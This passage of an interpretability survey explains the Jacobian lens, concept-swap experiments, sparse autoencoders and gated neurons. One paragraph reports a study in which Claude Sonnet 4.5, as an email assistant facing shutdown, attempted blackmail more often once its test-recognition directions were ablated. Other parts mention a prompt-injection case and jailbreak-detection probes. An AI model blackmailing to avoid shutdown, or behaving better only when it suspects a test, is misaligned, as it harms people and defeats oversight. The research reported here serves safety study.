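Nanda attributes the Jacobian's advantage over the tuned lens to what each map measures. The tuned lens, a regression, finds what usually accompanies "basketball" at the final layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of slightly increasing "basketball" while holding everything else fixed. This small change does not trigger the further processing that a strong "basketball" signal would.

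The two methods can give the same answer in special cases. By Stein's lemma, the average slope of a function equals the slope of its best straight-line fit if the input follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). For example, the function x³ has an average slope of 3 and a best-fit slope of 3 when x follows a standard Gaussian. If x is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3 but the best-fit slope is 1. Sparse features are not Gaussian, so the two methods can give different answers for them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to relate the J-lens to the best linear readout, and describes the errors that come from non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers.

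Averaging also favours features with consistent effects. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed that the J-lens preferentially finds what they call coherent features. Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise these as features along which a push grows from layer to layer and has consistent effects across positions and contexts. A feature without this consistency can disappear from the average. For example, a direction that raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half has an average effect of zero, although it changes the score in every context.

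### Reading intermediate steps

Completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two steps, or hops. The model must identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens ranked "spider" highly at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7" with 49, without writing out any steps. In the readouts at the last token, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. In a separate experiment, copying activations between prompts at these same depths affected the answer.

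In Sonnet 4.5, readable content appeared only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, after which the readouts mostly showed the next word. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations in this middle band a workspace, after a theory of conscious access in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

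### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction at layer ℓ for one word or piece of a word. Researchers can therefore use the J-lens to edit activations as well as read them. Barez and colleagues count this as an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which are mainly decoding tools.

The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors may be able to produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums with few terms and no negative weights:

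h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c ≥ 0

The J-space is the set of all points these sums can reach. Its size depends on k, which the researchers usually kept to 25 or less because about 25 vectors were meaningfully active at a time. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

Suppose there are only two J-lens vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k = 1. The J-space is two half-lines, one along each positive axis. The J-space component of (3, 1) is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). With k = 2, the J-space includes every point with no negative coordinates, so the remainder is zero. In practice, an algorithm searches for a good sum instead of checking every combination of words.

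In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. They edited the component to test whether it was important despite this small share.

### Swapping one concept for another

To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers exchange the strengths of the two concepts within the same activation. They first estimate both strengths together, because the two J-lens vectors overlap. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two vectors, V† is its pseudoinverse and c = V†h contains the strengths, the edit is

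h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 0, 5). A dot product would give "ant" a strength of 1.2 only because the two directions overlap. The joint estimate correctly gives "spider" a strength of 2 and "ant" a strength of 0. Exchanging these strengths changes the activation to (1.2, 1.6, 5). The last number stays the same because both directions have a zero in that position.

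When the team made this swap at every token in the web-spinning prompt, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6". A swap could also change a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally ended the next line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "the morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well.

They then ran 50 two-hop prompts, choosing a random replacement from the same category each time. A swap succeeded if the answer that fit the replacement became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

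The vector for "spider" might already contain part of the direction for "8", in which case swapping it for "ant" would insert some "6" directly, without a second step. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If the intermediate swap had worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

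### Variance and causal weight

Swapping J-lens vectors can change an answer, but swapping other representations of the same concept might change it just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made difference-of-means probes for the intermediate concepts in 90 two-hop prompts, using the method described above for China. They split each probe into a J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance.

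| Edit | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Swap the J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| Swap only the J-space components of the probes | 61% |
| Swap only the remainders | 28% |
| Swap only the remainders and hold the concept's J-space values fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder acts through the J-space. Editing the remainder can make later layers recompute the concept and write the new version into the J-space. To block this, the researchers reset the relevant J-space values to those from the unedited run. Most of the remaining effect then disappeared.

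The smaller component therefore had the larger effect on these answers. Variance measures how large a component is, but the component's effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. A component with 90% of the squared length is three times as long as one with 10%. If later layers multiply the smaller component by ten and leave the larger one unchanged, the smaller one has more than three times the effect.

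In measurements of the model's weights, the next MLP's output in the middle layers was about ten times larger for a J-lens vector than for a random direction of the same length. This only approximates what happens in normal use, because an MLP's response also depends on the rest of the activation. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variance could still discard the J-space component.

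Another experiment controlled for size by rescaling every edit to the same length. The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it, while the researchers tried to replace that item with another. Swapping the J-space components of the concept vectors brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, even though the J-space components held only 6–7% of the vectors' variance.

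The 6% figure shows that the remainder rarely overrides the J-space on these prompts. It does not prove that the remainder is useless on its own, because holding the J-space fixed keeps the original concept in place, and that concept conflicts with the edited remainder. The model might still be able to use the remainder if the J-space contained neither concept.

### Tasks that ignore the swap

Whether the J-space matters depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was evident but never stated, and swapped that language for another in the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

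When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all these tasks, but it affected only the answers that required naming the language or reasoning from it. A J-lens readout can therefore show information that the model does not use for the task at hand, which is also a weakness of probes.

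In another test, the model continued fixed-width text and broke the lines in roughly the right place, though no numbers appeared in the readouts. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts at 20 positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The curve of character counts found earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests one way a model could track line length without using words for numbers.

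To test a wider range of tasks, the team ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to produce next, so that the ablation would target intermediate reasoning. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts to near zero, but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

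### Where the J-lens fails

If later layers use one shared representation of a concept, the same swap should work for many questions about it. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the expected answer the model's top choice. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101.

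Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the activation had little similarity to the original concept's J-lens vector before the edit. Swaps of number words may work poorly because the model processes small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions that differ from the vectors for the corresponding words, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

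The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it misses concepts that have no single-token name or shows them in pieces. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection". Gurnee and colleagues offer preliminary ways of deriving vectors for longer phrases. The readout also does not show how concepts are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show which thing has eight of what.

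Readouts from roughly the first third of the model's layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. These layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could express in words, or the average Jacobian may fail to detect them because so many layers remain before the output. Even in the middle layers, some of the top words made no apparent sense.

### Nanda's replication and reservations

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 prompts. They reproduced the finding that English words for intermediate concepts appear when the model processes other languages, and that swapping these words changes the model's answer. The lens also recovered the intended words behind misspellings. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model named from a category.

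The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda suggests that the reason may be experimental error or that Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

He thinks the questions may have been too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", the model can reach "Paris" by adding the two, without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" would then change the answer even without a separate second step. The result on Claude is harder to explain this way, because the intermediate swap worked better than the answer swap in the middle layers. Still, the Qwen result shows that a successful swap is not enough to establish two-step reasoning.

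Despite these failures, Nanda accepts the main claim that models store some intermediate results in a space that the J-lens can partly read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds causal evidence from models that apply the same layers repeatedly. A lens that targeted the final state gave poor readouts in these models, so the study fitted lenses with different targets. Edits along the resulting directions changed the models' answers in the predicted ways.

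Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to produce false positives. He considers noise a bigger problem for editing than for reading. If the estimated direction is slightly wrong, an ablation removes only part of the concept. Strengthening the edit to remove the rest also pushes along the incorrect part of the vector.

For these reasons, Nanda recommends the J-lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. In one case, Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The J-lens readout inside those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had treated them as a prompt injection. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading.

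Nanda was less convinced by an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5, playing an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts. Ablating the directions for these and similar words cut the share of responses that described the scenario as a test from 71% to 3%, and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda pointed out that the ablation may simply have stopped the model from writing those words, which would itself affect what it did next. He still expected that recognising the test had some effect.

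### The J++ lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to the average itself. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, including positions whose Jacobians are very noisy. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, averages the Jacobians separately within each cluster, and combines the results. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the formula for eight clusters:

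J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readouts, though they can also be negative. They are trained on questions with a known intermediate step. For example, given "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", the lens should return "heart". The J++ lens also changes the backward pass to stop noise from building up through the model's rescaling steps and MLPs, and filters out spurious words afterwards.

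In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens identified intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens. Its weights come from questions similar to those in the tests, so the improvement may be smaller for concepts that play a different role. The J++ lens also requires labelled examples, which the J-lens does not. Like the J-lens, it is a single linear map at each layer that scores individual tokens, so "prompt injection" still appears as two separate words.

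## Learning a dictionary of features with sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples of a property, and the J-lens needs a word in the vocabulary, so neither can find a feature nobody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features without a list of concepts. Researchers collect many activations from one point in a model, and the SAE learns a dictionary of directions such that each activation is close to a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to work out what it represents.

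In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a parallel project at Anthropic applied the method to small language models and found directions with recognisable meanings, such as Arabic text. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024). Many of the studies below use these SAEs.

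### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take an activation x with n numbers and a dictionary of M directions, where M is much larger than n. The SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a code f, a list of M strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction (a column of W_dec), then adds the results and the constant b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂. Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features the model itself may use.

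The original training loss was

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes the strengths towards zero. Without this penalty, the SAE could reproduce every activation by mixing hundreds of directions that have no individual meaning.

For example, suppose the dictionary contains the three directions from the toy model of superposition, which have length one and are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is (0.9, 0.1), and the encoder takes its dot product with each direction, which gives 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. Only one direction may be active, so the encoder keeps the largest value and the code is (0.9, 0, 0). The reconstruction is then (0.9, 0), and the squared error is 0² + 0.1² = 0.01.

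Allowing two active directions would remove the error, since 0.96 of (1, 0) plus 0.12 of (−0.5, 0.87) gives (0.9, 0.1). But if the 0.1 is only interference from other features, the second direction describes noise. The loss is the same whether or not the 0.1 is meaningful, so whether the code includes the second direction depends on how sparse the researcher makes it.

### Variants and the faults they address

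The L1 penalty lowers the strengths of directions that belong in the code as well as those that don't. With λ = 0.2, the best code in the example is (0.8, 0, 0), because reducing the strength from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the penalty by 0.02 and raises the squared error by only 0.01. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it makes reconstructions consistently too short.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty, so training no longer pushes it to understate feature strengths. It keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero. However, it uses k latents on every token, whether the activation is simple or complicated. BatchTopK instead chooses the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

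A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.3, an entry of 0.9 stays at 0.9 and an entry of 0.2 becomes zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents, known as L0, instead of the sum of their strengths, which again avoids shrinkage. Because a count jumps instead of changing smoothly, training has to use approximate gradients for the thresholds. McDougall and colleagues preferred JumpReLU because it gave slightly better reconstructions at the same sparsity. They also penalised latents that were active very often, which eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. Frequent latents tend to be harder to interpret, but some may track common features.

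Large dictionaries tend to break general concepts into special cases. Matryoshka SAEs address this by arranging the latents in nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. For example, the first group might contain 1,000 latents, the next those 1,000 plus 3,000 more, and so on up to the full dictionary. The smallest group has no room for special cases, so general concepts are more likely to get a latent there. McDougall and colleagues used this training scheme with JumpReLU.

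### Layer, width, sparsity and data

An SAE usually covers a single layer, so a researcher has to choose which one. As earlier sections described, features in early layers tend to track the input, and those in late layers tend to affect the next word directly. The two largest recent open releases cover every layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, covers only the residual stream. *SAEPO* (2026), a method that uses SAE latents to help train models, needs only one layer from each model.

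| Source | Models | Directions in the dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| *SAEPO* | Two Qwen3 models and OLMo-3-7B | 32 times the model's width | 8 or 16 |

For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, *Qwen-Scope* uses about 64,000 directions. With 50 active, fewer than one in a thousand contributes to each reconstruction. Wider dictionaries have room for rarer features but take more resources to train and search. In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to its Gemma 3 SAEs, Google recommends 64,000 or 256,000 directions, with 30 to 60 active, for most purposes.

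The best sparsity depends on the purpose. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. When few latents were active per token, the latent for a given letter rarely activated on words starting with other letters, but it missed many words that did start with that letter. When many latents were active, it missed fewer of those words but activated more often on the wrong ones.

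An SAE's training text should resemble the text researchers will use it on. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the kind of text Gemma 3 had learned from, then fine-tuned copies of them on chat responses for the chat versions. *Qwen-Scope* used private pretraining data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a public dataset for the chat versions of Qwen3, which makes the training easier to reproduce.

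Training an SAE on more text soon does little to improve its reconstructions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much predictive performance Qwen3-8B retains when reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale where replacing them with zeros scores 0. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.984, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.989.

During training, some latents stop activating altogether. *Qwen-Scope* prevents most of this with an extra loss term. A few model activations, often at the first token of a text, are large enough to dominate the squared error, so the Qwen team filtered them out.

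### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one latent may split into several narrower ones. A "mathematics" latent might become "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope SAE with separate latents for tokens that start with "l" and tokens that start with "L". They detect this splitting by training a classifier on one latent, then on two, and checking whether accuracy jumps. Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognise, but it means the size of the dictionary partly determines which concepts appear in it.

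Absorption is more serious, because a latent appears to track a general concept but fails to activate on some examples of it. In a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16,000 directions, one latent activated on most tokens that begin with "S" but not on "short". Another latent, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the token "short" has the activation (1, 1). With a separate latent for each feature, the SAE would activate both at strength 1. But training can rotate the "short" latent to (0.71, 0.71), so that it absorbs the first letter. The SAE can then activate it at strength 1.41 and leave the "S" latent at zero. The reconstruction is still perfect, with one active latent instead of two and an L1 total of 1.41 instead of 2.

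Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles to each other. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present.

In Gemma-2-2B, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for words starting with "S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, which compensated for the difference. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the effect came from the latent's first-letter information and not from some other aspect of "short".

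They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. More training data can also make it worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the measured absorption fraction for Qwen3-8B rose from 2.6% after 5 million tokens to 12% after 500 million.

A latent that appears to detect deception could have similar gaps. Looking at the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal them, because the gaps are texts that should activate it but don't. Finding them takes labelled examples or a probe, which reduces the benefit of training without labels. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but a researcher who uses a latent as a detector still has to test for absorption.

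### The error that remains

SAEs never reproduce activations exactly. The error is usually measured as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this fraction for released SAEs. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 directions left 23% of the variance unexplained with 38 latents active per token, and 19% with 76.

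The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct may matter more than its size suggests. In the J-lens experiments, a component with a small share of the variance affected answers more than the rest did. Training an SAE to minimise squared error gives no extra weight to a small component of this kind.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) examined what determines the output language of Gemma 3 4B. Copying activations at the last token of a prompt from one translation task to another made the model switch to English around layer 16, but no sparse set of SAE latents reproduced this effect. Copying an activation from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, as did adding the difference between two average activations as a single direction.

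Later in the model, by contrast, they found a few latents that clearly distinguished closely related languages, but editing the last token there did not change the model's choice. So a clear latent doesn't guarantee a causal role at that position, and a direction may have a strong effect without any clear latent for it.

Training the SAE on the model's predictions as well as its activations is a partial remedy. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some SAEs with an added penalty for how much the model's next-word probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This encourages the SAE to keep information that affects the output, even if the squared error stays the same.

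### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that an SAE's dictionary is not simply the set of features that the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, which fix shrinkage, varied more between seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

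The shared latents appear to matter more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

Some of the disagreement arises when a feature occupies a plane, as the circle of weekdays does. Any two suitable directions in that plane describe it equally well, so different runs can find the same plane but choose different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data, where SAEs recovered the correct subspace but not the same individual latents. A researcher who compares dictionaries one latent at a time would count this as a failure, although both runs found the same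 structure.

This weakens the idea that each latent is a basic unit of the model. It is less of a problem for claims about the stable latents or about groups of latents that span the same space. A simple precaution is to train a second SAE and check whether a latent of interest reappears.

### Good scores from random networks

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, measures reconstruction quality, how well single latents classify labelled concepts, how often absorption occurs, and how well edits to latents change one concept without disturbing others. It also scores interpretability by testing whether a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict where it activates.

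Several of these scores can be high even when a model's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability scores and reconstruction measures were similar for the trained and random models. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the interpretability scores fell to near chance.

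The likely reason is that text itself has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. Any one word appears in few places, and a latent that activates only on that word is easy to describe. However, the interpretability score does not reflect one difference between the random and trained models. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

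In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. In some SAEs, they froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In others, they let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its starting point.

| Measure | Constrained SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
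| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one concept selectively | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the constrained SAEs could still learn part of a real feature. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start. Even so, an interpretability score of 0.90 is little evidence that an SAE has learned real features if an SAE with such constraints gets 0.87.

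Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features, packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of these types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all very common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

An SAE can explain most of the variance and still learn the wrong dictionary. Features may be easier to recover in real models, because interference in this test is about 0.45 by the earlier √(k/d) estimate, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. But crowding alone does not explain the other SAEs' failures, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same space when all were equally common.

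### Simple probes against SAEs

In 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that people already cared about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the original activations, mainly from Gemma-2-9B.

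Picking the best SAE after seeing the test results would have been unfair, so the study simulated a researcher who tries several methods on validation data and uses the best one. It then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when data was scarce or one class was rare. With mislabelled examples, they did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

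They also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Discarding the less relevant latents slightly improved the probe's performance on the altered test.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the project, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. They also doubted that better reconstruction leads to better results on practical tasks.

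In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task. They tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. The test set included jailbreaks absent from training and requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat harmful-sounding text in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on one SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents were enough to fit it and to classify similar examples, but performance dropped noticeably on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction also did significantly worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the relevant information.

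The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this and other negative results. They noted that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, a probe can combine many concepts into a useful classifier, while the SAE correctly represents them separately. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a faulty dictionary.

SAEs also did worse at steering. In a study of 500 concepts described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), prompting and fine-tuning were both better than SAE latents at making a model write about a chosen topic. Arad and colleagues have since narrowed the gap by choosing latents by their effect on the output.

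### Where SAEs still help

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the conclusions drawn from the probing experiments. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments instead tested whether a classifier benefits from depending on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs, and that the team had also based its decision on absorption, missing features and the shortage of convincing successes.

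Marks's argument about probes is sound. A linear probe trained on good labels is close to the ideal tool for a labelled concept, and an SAE is at a disadvantage because it has already discarded information. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about situations without labels.

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing two kinds of task. In the negative results, the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect or promote it. In the positive results, the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, SAEs can suggest which properties of headlines predict how many readers click on them. The concept may be familiar, such as surprise, but nobody had to propose it beforehand.

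SAE probes can also help debug datasets. Using them, Smith and colleagues quickly noticed that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They cleaned the data before comparing SAE probes with linear probes, which may have helped the linear probes too. But they thought they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets with simpler methods.

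In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team examined an English answer that the model had mixed Chinese into. They ranked the latents by strength and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing that latent removed the mixing. Chinese is easy to label, though, so a difference of means might have worked as well.

Marks sees more value in cases where researchers know about an unwanted concept but lack data that isolates it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed latents that appeared to represent gender, without needing examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well on the same task. Marks concluded that the task was easier than expected, but he still thinks removing latents could help where no such shortcut exists. A commenter doubted that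 such cases would often arise, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

SAEs perform better against a model's own neurons than against trained probes. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that SAE latents separated concepts more clearly than neurons did, and that partly suppressing the latents gave more precise control over individual concepts.

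Someone still has to work out what each latent represents, and many latents are hard to label simply. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked which output tokens each latent in two Gemma 2 models promotes. Only about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, though that share depends on the thresholds used. A latent outside that quarter may still have a specific effect, such as changing which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on.

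## Using a model's own neurons as features

A model's own neurons avoid two problems with sparse autoencoders, which leave out part of each activation and can learn a different dictionary when trained with a new random seed. Together, the neurons compute an MLP's output exactly, and researchers don't have to train anything to obtain them. Most of the field stopped using neurons as features because so many looked polysemantic. In 2026 several teams tried them again and got better results by looking at what each neuron adds to the residual stream and how strongly it activates.

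### How a gated neuron works

The hidden units described so far each compute one dot product with the incoming vector. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, whose neurons compute two. In SwiGLU, a common version, a neuron that receives the vector x computes

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

and adds a × w_down to the residual stream. The three w vectors are learned weights. The function SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. A strongly negative g therefore closes the gate, and the neuron adds almost nothing.

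| g | u | Activation a | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | A large positive multiple of w_down |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | A large negative multiple of w_down |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | Almost nothing |

Because the two signs add opposite vectors, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each neuron as two features. When the gate is wide open, a is roughly g × u, which equals

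¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The activation is strongly positive only when the input x points roughly along w_gate + w_up, and strongly negative only when x points roughly along w_gate − w_up. The positive and negative halves of the neuron each have one input direction and one output direction, much like an SAE latent.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it, but this can mislead. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John), and it promotes the output "John" in both cases. The two topics have nothing obvious in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged only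 by the texts that activate it. An automated description of when it activates does not mention the name.

The sign of the activation also matters. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds a positive multiple of −w_down. If adding w_down once lowers the score of "John" by 1, an activation of −8 raises it by 8. A researcher who looked up the words that w_down promotes without checking the sign would get the wrong list.

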